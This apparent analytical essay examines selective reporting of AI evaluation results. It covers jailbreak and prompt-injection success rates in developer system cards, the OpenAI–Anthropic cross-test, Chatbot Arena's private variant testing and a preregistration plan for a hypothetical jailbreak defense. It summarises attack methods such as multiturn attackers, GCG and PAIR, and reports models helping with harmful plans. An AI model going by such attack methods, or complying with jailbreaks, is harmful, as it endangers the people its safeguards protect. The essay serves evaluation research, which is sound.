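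OpenAI has published two figures for Astra that coincidentally both work out at 8.5%. In the cyber jailbreak tests, the model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. On a benchmark of 1,810 prompt injection attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan test measured a different kind of attack and had safeguards switched on.

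OpenAI also dropped two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from the September card. It said recent models had saturated them, meaning scores were too close to perfect to be informative. This is clearly right for Connectors, since the three GPT-5.6 models had scored between 99.9% and 100% in July. But on Search and Function-Calling, OpenAI had reported only 91.0% for Sol, 94.6% for the smaller Terra and 89.7% for Luna, the smallest of the three.

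Astra may well have closed this gap. On OpenAI's newer automated tests of indirect prompt injection, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. However, OpenAI didn't publish Astra's final score on the test it was retiring, so readers can't check its claim that the test was saturated.

### What the Claude Opus 4.5 figures measure

VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with several of OpenAI's cards and reported attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. These are easy to mistake for jailbreak figures, and the article is inconsistent about their source. It first attributes them to coding environments, but later gives the same 4.7% as Opus 4.5's score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, against 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1.

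The figures probably come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and the coding label is probably a mistake, although the same model could score 4.7% on two separate tests. Either way, the tests involved attacks on agents, so the 63.0% doesn't mean that someone who tries 100 jailbreaks in an ordinary chat will get an answer to 63% of harmful requests.

The increase from 4.7% to 63.0% is also slower than it would be if every target were equally vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed against about 38% of targets after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, so some targets were probably much harder to break than others.

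In VentureBeat's comparison table, the attack success rate after one attempt in coding is 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1. According to the article, the GPT-5 figure comes from security firms that tested the model before OpenAI patched it, while the o1 figure comes from OpenAI's system card. Different people ran different attacks, so the roughly 19-fold difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is not a reliable measure of their relative vulnerability. VentureBeat acknowledges that differences in testing make direct comparison difficult, but still puts the figures in the same row.

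If VentureBeat reported the source correctly, Anthropic published the 63.0% rate for repeated attempts as well as the 4.7% rate for one attempt, although the lower figure alone would have looked better. The article lists OpenAI's rates after 100 attempts as "not published" for GPT-5, o3 and o1. OpenAI's 2026 cards plot results against the number of attempts, so this criticism is now partly out of date.

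### Reviews of what developers disclose

Reviews that compare several developers have mostly covered tests for dangerous capabilities and paid less attention to jailbreak scores. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 post from the research organization FAR.AI, argues for publishing results both with and without mitigations, as Bowen and colleagues do. It found that developers differed widely in what they had published by then.

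| Developer and model | Safety evaluations published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | With and without mitigations |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Only for versions that refuse less |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Only with mitigations |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A statement that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic evaluations with mitigations |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None |

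All of these models are old now, and the table doesn't describe the same companies' current cards, but it shows why a single type of result can mislead. The post describes a small demonstration in which four models were given questions about chemistry that could be misused, then the same questions rewritten as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report that covered only knowledge would have made the two models look equally risky.

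Compliance rates alone would also have been misleading. o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but Claude and Gemini answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. o1 would probably be the most useful of the three to an attacker who found a way past the refusals. The post calls the exercise a proof of concept and its risk thresholds arbitrary.

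In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 in more detail: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and the researchers invited each company to dispute the findings.

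For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic met up to 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind up to 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse.

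One of their examples probably isn't selective reporting, though it looks like it. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. The easier version therefore didn't show an increase in a dangerous ability. But the creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have ignored it.

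A developer can also publish an unfavorable result but draw little attention to it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that the safeguards had become worse at stopping prompt injection and that the models handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic had reported both declines, but under a headline the reviewers considered reassuring.

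The results are in the card, so this isn't selective reporting, but it may have much the same effect on someone who reads only the summary. OpenAI did better on this point with Astra by stating in the card's opening summary that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. But Simula found regressions similar to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and considers the problem common across the leading developers.

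Simula also noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test data that had leaked into training, but found that it still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about such leaks and about how its models compared with competitors' models. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complained that OpenAI's card lacks much of what Anthropic's cards contain. Critics can find more problems when a company discloses more, so a long list of complaints about one company's card may partly reflect how much it published.

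### The OpenAI–Anthropic cross-test

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the tests. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and Anthropic used the same six.

OpenAI included its StrongREJECT-based test. The two Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly more vulnerable. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the responses, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by the automated grader caused most of this apparent gap.

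The grader was especially error-prone when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing outright. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without appearing to discriminate. The grader gave Sonnet 4 credit for refusing but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. Such errors affected every model but were more common with the Claude models.

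Goodness@0.1 magnifies these mistakes because it counts only the responses with the worst grades. Suppose a model gives 1,200 harmless responses and the grader wrongly marks 12 of them as fully harmful. The average over all responses would be 99%, but Goodness@0.1 would be 90%, because all 12 mistakes fall in the worst 10%, or 120 responses. A small difference in how accurately a grader scores two companies' models can therefore look like a real difference in safety.

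This could happen without any selective reporting. A developer normally builds and checks its grader on its own models, so the grader may be better at recognizing how those models refuse. The automated scores alone would have favored OpenAI's own reasoning models, even if nobody chose the grader for that reason. OpenAI checked the errors and reported that they had mainly hurt a competitor, which is evidence of good faith.

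Prompt selection can also favor a competitor. One of OpenAI's tests used conversations in which the user tries to make the model violate its system prompt. Human testers had found these conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them on Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said was expected because the attacks had targeted its own models. The same bias favors Astra over older GPT models in the September card.

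In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor without giving away answers, then tried to talk it into giving them. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did extremely well and beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI's models also accept a "developer message" that takes priority over the user's messages. When OpenAI used one, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%. OpenAI left these better scores out of the main comparison because the Claude models had no equivalent, but it reported them in the text.

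Anthropic's half focused less on jailbreaks in the narrow sense. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a Claude-based agent played users who wanted help with harmful plans, often after giving the tested model a system prompt that encouraged cooperation. The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then graded the conversations, usually without being told which model had written the responses.

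GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 sometimes helped too but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They consider clear differences between models more reliable.

The two companies' tests gave different results for o4-mini. It was among the strong models on OpenAI's test, but Bowman and colleagues found that it, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, was worse than o3 at refusing to help with misuse. Both results may be correct, since the tests measure different things. If OpenAI had published only its own test, readers would have had little reason to suspect a difference between o3 and o4-mini.

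Each company reported some results that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 was often as good as its own best models or better, and OpenAI found that Claude was best at following the system prompt over the user. This is limited evidence of how the companies report results in their ordinary system cards, because each knew that the other would publish too, and Anthropic shared its results with OpenAI before release. A misleading comparison would have been easy to challenge. Each company also chose which of its internal tests to run, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that designing such tests involves an enormous number of choices.

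### How a rerun could detect selection in defense papers

The evidence described so far shows little about whether defense authors pick favorable results. One way to find out is to rerun many published defenses under their original test conditions, as Fang and colleagues did for 30 attacks.

Suppose every defense has a true attack success rate of 10%, and each author runs five 100-prompt tests and publishes only the lowest score. The published scores will average about 6.5%, while reruns with fresh prompts will average 10%.

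Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.5 points for one defense. Across 30 defenses, the standard error of the average gap would be only about 0.7 points, so an average gap of 3.5 would be hard to explain by chance. Rerunning 30 defenses could therefore provide evidence about selective reporting in the field, even if it couldn't identify which authors had selected their results.

Rerunning the reported benchmark would miss authors who chose an easy one, because the rerun would confirm the low score. The testers would need to run other benchmarks too. Even then, a higher score on an unreported benchmark could mean that the author never tried it.

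Reruns can also make honest authors seem to have exaggerated. Defenses, like the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, may come out weaker when rebuilt without the original code. Testers should therefore use the authors' code where possible and report results under the original attacks separately from results under stronger new ones. Only a gap under the original attacks suggests a problem with the published number.

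### Reasons for leaving tests out

A saturated test can still show when a new model gets worse, even though saturation is often a good reason to stop relying on a test. OpenAI says it checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which suggests that it finds it useful to rerun old attacks. Publishing the result would add only a line to a long system card.

New threats are a stronger reason for changing tests. A fixed list of prompts from 2024 is a poor measure of how a model handles an attacker who adapts over a long conversation, so OpenAI's move to multiturn attacks was probably an improvement. But a new threat doesn't justify dropping the old score as soon as a new test is added, especially when reporting both scores for one round would let readers connect the two series.

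Publishing the most effective jailbreak prompts would help attackers, and a company may not want to reveal exactly which dangerous requests its model answers. These concerns justify withholding prompts and responses much more than withholding an overall success rate. STREAM allows for them, and Reed and colleagues gave developers credit for omitted sensitive details if a third party confirmed them. They also suggest publishing a single example question, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary.

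Limited computing power is a weak reason for a large developer to drop a small benchmark. OpenAI says that it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different requests) in GPT-5.6. Its StrongREJECT-based test needed about 1,200 responses per model, which takes trivial computation by comparison. Staff time may be a bigger constraint, because someone has to check the grader's mistakes and developers sometimes have little time to test models before release. Limited computing power is a much better reason for an academic group with a few GPUs.

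### Why a missing test is weak evidence

No developer could reasonably publish the result of every jailbreak test, and most readers can't tell whether a missing result was withheld or the test was never run. Some developers share more details with government institutes than they publish.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little we learn from an ordinary omission. Suppose half of all developers select favorable results. Those who select leave out a particular benchmark 80% of the time, and those who don't select leave it out 70% of the time because they run only a few tests anyway. If the benchmark is missing from a card, the probability that the developer selects is

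$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.53$$

The omission raises the probability only from 50% to 53%.

A test that appeared in several earlier cards and then disappeared without explanation would be more suspicious. If 40% of developers who report selectively and 10% of the others would drop such a test, the same calculation gives 80%. This result depends heavily on the 10%, which is invented. Developers often redesign their tests, so the real figure could be much higher, which would make the evidence much weaker. A stated reason also helps only if readers can check it. The near-perfect scores OpenAI published in July support its claim about Connectors, but it didn't publish the score needed to check its claim about Search and Function-Calling.

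Outsiders can sometimes rerun a test that a developer has dropped, if the test is public. If the new model does much worse on it than the old one, the omission looks more suspicious, though someone would still have to show that the developer knew. Filters complicate the comparison, because most outsiders can test only the finished product with its filters, while the developer may have measured the model without them. If a developer drops a private test, as OpenAI could with its multiturn attackers, outsiders cannot rerun it.

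## What selection did to other AI leaderboards

Selection is easier to study elsewhere in AI than in jailbreak reporting, because outsiders have counted private tests or recomputed a ranking under many choices of dataset. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, so developers had a strong reason to want high scores.

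The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but a model that mostly faced weak opponents would then look too good. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from pairwise contests. With the scaling used for chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A 100-point lead means that A should win 64% of its matchups with B. A 50-point lead means 57%, and a 10-point lead means only about 51%.

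The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. If a company enters one model once, luck is about as likely to raise its score as to lower it, but if the company enters several models and keeps the highest score, luck will usually have raised that score.

### Private tests on a public site

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about 2 million matchups, 243 models and 42 providers. They found that LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, let some companies test several anonymous variants of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of 5,800 matchups from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

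Singh and colleagues consider these counts conservative. For example, Meta had 16 more variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. But the researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained or whether it chose a variant because of its score. They also found that companies with closed models received more user data from the Arena, and that the Arena removed open models more often, which could distort the ranking in other ways.

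Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

### How much the best of several variants gains

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating votes for a family of variants with an average score of 1200, estimating each variant's score, and keeping the highest. The paper's summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, but its full description puts it at about 50 points from 20. LMArena's objections refer to an "original plot" that showed more than 100 points, so the larger figure may be left over from an earlier version. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several variants, while the stronger family's developer could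 submit only one.

They also tried this on the real Arena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. They then compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release.

| Models submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
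|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 | 1052 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 | 1059 | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point gap must be noise, since the models were identical. It overstates the benefit of choosing the better score, because a company that submits only one copy has an even chance of getting that score anyway. The average benefit is 8.5 points, the difference between the higher score and the average of the two. The 38-point gap is more likely to include a real difference, but the uncertainty on each score is roughly 20 to 30 points, so some of that gap is probably luck.

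A rough calculation shows how luck and real differences could combine. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. To gain 50 points by choosing the best of 20 variants, a company would need variants whose measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck would then account for about

$$50 \times \frac{11^2}{27^2} \approx 8$$

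of the 50 points. The other 42 would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants, and would remain after the site collected more votes.

### The operators' reply

LMArena made much the same distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on a variance that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily and that the Arena's data did not support. LMArena estimated the effect of pre-release testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It attributed any larger gain to a better model, and said a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

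Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. But if companies' variants really differ, 11 points underestimates what they gain by choosing among them. Whether the extra gain is a problem depends on whether the company releases the variant it chose and whether Arena voters' preferences are a good measure of quality.

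LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was within expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise even if the gap isn't statistically significant.

LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, counting vision models. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this.

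### What has changed since

Arena, as the organization now calls itself, still allows private testing of several variants. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, a company can withdraw an unreleased model before testing ends, and Arena shares the results with the company privately. But the company can't stop the testing of a publicly available model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing any score.

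Arena did adopt safeguards against luck. LMArena had planned to label a score "provisional" only if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 rules apply a similar label to every model that a company first tested anonymously, but require only "enough" fresh votes to remove it. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena keeps counting those votes, another 2,000 would still leave it about 7 points too high. Arena also now shows a range of ranks for each model, based on the confidence intervals, which makes it easier to see when a difference of a few places could be noise.

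### The Llama 4 version that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. Several testers reported that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The experimental version ranked second on the Arena but fell to fifth when the site adjusted for presentation style.

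In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from providers. LMArena also released more than 2,000 matchups for public inspection, said it was adding the downloadable version to the Arena, and promised to update its policies. Arena now requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

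Meta did disclose part of this. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta did not say on the entry that the score didn't apply to the free model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta to found his own company and criticized it on other matters too, but Meta's own announcement supports his account at least for the Arena score.

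### Choosing the datasets

A researcher can also keep the model the same and choose which datasets to test it on. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 methods for predicting future values of a series, such as a shop's sales or a road's traffic, on 13 datasets. They then looked for small groups of datasets on which each method did well. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets.

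When four datasets were chosen to suit each method, six of the 13 (46%) could come first, and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were about 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% could reach the top three. One method, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets but could come first on a well-chosen group of five.

There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counted if it won on just one of these combinations. The percentages therefore show what a researcher could achieve by searching for favorable datasets, not how often researchers do this. Roque and colleagues also count random choices as cherry-picking, because a small sample can make the wrong method look best even when nobody intends to mislead. They found that testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong best method by about 40%.

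*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example. It proposes a deliberately silly method of comparing two series: throwing away the first quarter of each and measuring the distance between the rest. The method did badly across the full archive but clearly beat the baseline on 20 hand-picked datasets. The paper points out that a reader who sees such a subset in a real study has essentially no way of knowing whether the researchers chose it before or after computing the results.

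### Choosing the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules an AI system has to work out by playing. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that shows it each game and controls what it remembers between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

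| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result under each harness, so they compare maximum effort with high effort. The gap is about 36 points with both at maximum effort and about 45 points with both at high effort.

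ARC Prize published every score in this table and labeled the harnesses, so this isn't selective reporting, but it shows how much a defensible choice of setup can matter. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing providers because it gives them all the same interface. OpenAI had argued for the other approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) because its own products preserve reasoning in this way. It reported that the change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

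OpenAI investigated the original score because it seemed too low. OpenAI may well have been right about the cause, but it would have had less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score.

Careful labeling also didn't stop people from comparing scores from the two setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and that The Next Web's own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was far ahead on that harness too, but the mixed comparison added 37 points to its lead.

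### What carries over to jailbreak scores

AI companies could test in private and publish only their best Arena result, which could raise their scores. Developers and defense authors can also run jailbreak tests in private and publish only the results they like, so their published attack success rates are probably too low. This comparison is limited, though, because the Arena differs from jailbreak testing in several ways.

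Developers have at least as much opportunity to hide results with jailbreak tests. Companies needed LMArena's cooperation to test private variants, and Singh and colleagues could count those variants because they appeared on a public website. A developer that runs a jailbreak benchmark on its own computers needs nobody's permission and leaves no public record. But we can't use the number 27 to estimate how many jailbreak tests a typical developer runs before publishing one.

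Selection by score is harder to show for jailbreak results than for the Arena, where it was an accepted purpose of private testing. LMArena's *FAQ* explains that AI companies test many variations to find the best one. Developers also run many jailbreak tests to find and fix weaknesses, so a large number of unpublished results isn't evidence that they picked the lowest scores to publish. A defense author who runs eight benchmarks only for a paper and publishes three can't give that reason, although a page limit might explain the omissions.

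The biggest difference from the Arena is that someone reporting a jailbreak score can choose the prompts, the judge, the attacks and the number of attempts, as well as the version of the model. Companies on the Arena all faced the same voting system and formula, so they could choose only which version of their model to enter. LMArena's best defense of private testing is that it helps companies find better models. That defense doesn't apply to a developer who picks an easy benchmark, because an easier benchmark doesn't make the model any harder to jailbreak.

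LMArena's defense does apply to a developer who tests several versions of a model on one fixed jailbreak benchmark and releases the most resistant. If the versions really differ in resistance, users get a safer model. But luck partly determines which version scores lowest, so its score will still be too low on average, just like the lowest of several benchmark scores. The developer could avoid this by retesting the chosen version on new prompts and publishing the second score, much as Arena uses fresh votes.

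Without such a retest, luck probably does more lasting damage to jailbreak scores than to Arena scores. Arena scores keep changing as people vote, which gradually removes the luck, but a score in a system card or a paper normally doesn't change. Jailbreak benchmarks also tend to be small. A 10% rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. After 3,000 votes, an Arena score's standard error corresponds to less than 1 percentage point in the model's chance of winning a matchup.

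Jailbreak benchmarks also differ in substance, so someone reporting results can choose an easy one. More data wouldn't remove this source of bias, and the time-series study is a better guide to it than the Arena. The study is especially relevant to defense papers, whose authors usually choose the benchmarks and run the rival defenses themselves.

However, the 46% figure can't be assumed to hold for jailbreak defenses, because it depends on how much the ranking of forecasting methods changes between datasets, and the ranking of defenses may change more or less. If one defense beats the others on every benchmark, no choice of benchmarks can make a rival look best. Llama 2 had the lowest average rate under all three judges that Nguyen and colleagues tried, which suggests that some rankings are stable. But Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 were vulnerable to different kinds of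 attack, which suggests that others aren't. Both studies compared models. Researchers could settle the question for defenses by running a dozen of them on every major jailbreak benchmark and counting how many could rank first on some set of three.

A 50-point gain on the Arena has no equivalent in percentage points of attack success rate (ASR) either, because an Arena score measures how a model does against other models. Very small gains can also change a model's Arena rank, since 17 points covered four places. A developer whose jailbreak scores appear only in its own system card gets less from a small improvement, and may care more about keeping ASR below some level that looks safe.

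The ARC-AGI-3 result supports a narrower claim, that a score can depend heavily on parts of the setup that can't be identified from the model's name. This is true of jailbreak tests too, but the direction of the effect is harder to predict. Letting a model remember more helped it play games. In a long conversation with an attacker, better memory might help the model notice a suspicious pattern, or it might give the attacker more to exploit. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to jailbreak tests, because forgetting earlier reasoning is a particular disadvantage in games that a model must learn by playing.

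The Llama 4 episode has the closest parallel in jailbreak reporting, because a developer could test a model with extra safeguards and release it without them. For example, an open-weight model's system card might give the ASR with a filter that users have to install separately. Outsiders caught the Llama 4 mismatch quickly because they could download the released model and LMArena could put it through the same test. They could check a jailbreak score the same way if the developer used a public benchmark and fully described its settings. With a private benchmark, a higher ASR in someone else's test could always be due to different prompts or a different judge.

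## Whether preregistration would help

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a plan before they see any results. The plan states which tests they will run, how they will analyze them and which results they will report. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers post the plan on a public website that time-stamps it, follow it as closely as they can and report any departures. They can still change the plan or try something new. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, explains that preregistration makes those changes visible.

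In a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan and accepts or rejects it for publication before the results exist. Chris Chambers, who chairs a committee on registered reports supported by the Center for Open Science, argues that this gives authors a reason to tell the most accurate story instead of the most beautiful one. Like an ordinary preregistration, a registered report makes selective reporting easier to notice, but it also removes much of the motive for it.

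### A plan for a jailbreak test

Imagine a defense called Harbor, a filter that checks a model's answers before the user sees them. Its authors could deposit this plan before testing it:

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of an open-weight model, with a fixed system prompt and temperature and no other filters, tested with and without Harbor |
| Prompts | All 313 StrongREJECT requests, and all 100 harmful and 100 benign JailbreakBench requests |
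| Judge and threshold | StrongREJECT's rubric with a named grading model and a cutoff of 0.5, plus HarmBench's classifier as a second judge |
| Attacks | GCG, PAIR and plain repetition of the request, each with listed settings |
| Attempt budget | 50 attempts per harmful request for each attack |
| Aggregation rule | A request counts as broken if any of the 50 attempts succeeds; the authors also report first-attempt scores |
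| Stopping rule | Make all 50 attempts even after a success, and don't extend or shorten the test because of the scores |
| Headline result | The ASR for PAIR on the StrongREJECT requests after 50 attempts, according to the rubric |
| Standard for success | Harbor must at least halve the headline ASR and block no more than five of the benign requests |
| Publication | Every listed result, even if Harbor fails |

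The benign requests are there because a filter that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defenses rarely properly report the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering benign requests.

With two sets of harmful prompts, three attacks, two judges and two ways of counting attempts, the plan produces 24 ASRs for the defended model. Suppose the headline ASR falls from 60% to 34%, which is a useful improvement but misses the standard Harbor's authors set. Suppose also that the first-attempt ASR for GCG on JailbreakBench, as judged by the classifier, falls from 21% to 3%. Without a plan, the authors could publish only this second result and advertise an 86% reduction. They can still mention it if they have a plan, but readers will expect to see the 34% too.

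Developers can easily leave the standard for success out of a report. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) checklist gives credit for stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues applied it to three developers' reports, and none gave any such results. For full credit, a report must also state whether the developer registered these criteria beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

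A plan should also state how small a weakness the test could detect, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends. If a system has a true ASR of 1% and the tester tries 100 requests once each, the chance of seeing no successes is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a defense, a test of 313 requests has about a 4% chance of recording no successful jailbreaks. An author who calculates this chance before testing will find it harder to present a lucky result of zero from a small test as proof of safety.

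### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Large American heart trials reported far fewer benefits after researchers began to register their main outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published later had all been registered beforehand, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

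The registered trials also suggest how selection might have worked earlier. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their main outcome, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the old rate.

However, every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer a cause, but they did find evidence against some other explanations, such as a move away from placebo comparisons. 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later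 ones compared the treatment with a placebo.

The timing of registration is another weakness. According to the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so nobody could have registered them there at the outset. The researchers may still have declared their main outcome before seeing the results, but the study doesn't establish this for each trial.

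The difference in psychology is just as large. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports contain fewer false positives, make negative results easier to publish, or both. But researchers may also choose the format more often for hypotheses they doubt. We can't tell from a comparison of published papers how much of the 52-point gap comes from that choice.

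Registration doesn't guarantee that researchers follow the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones without a proper explanation. The papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new.

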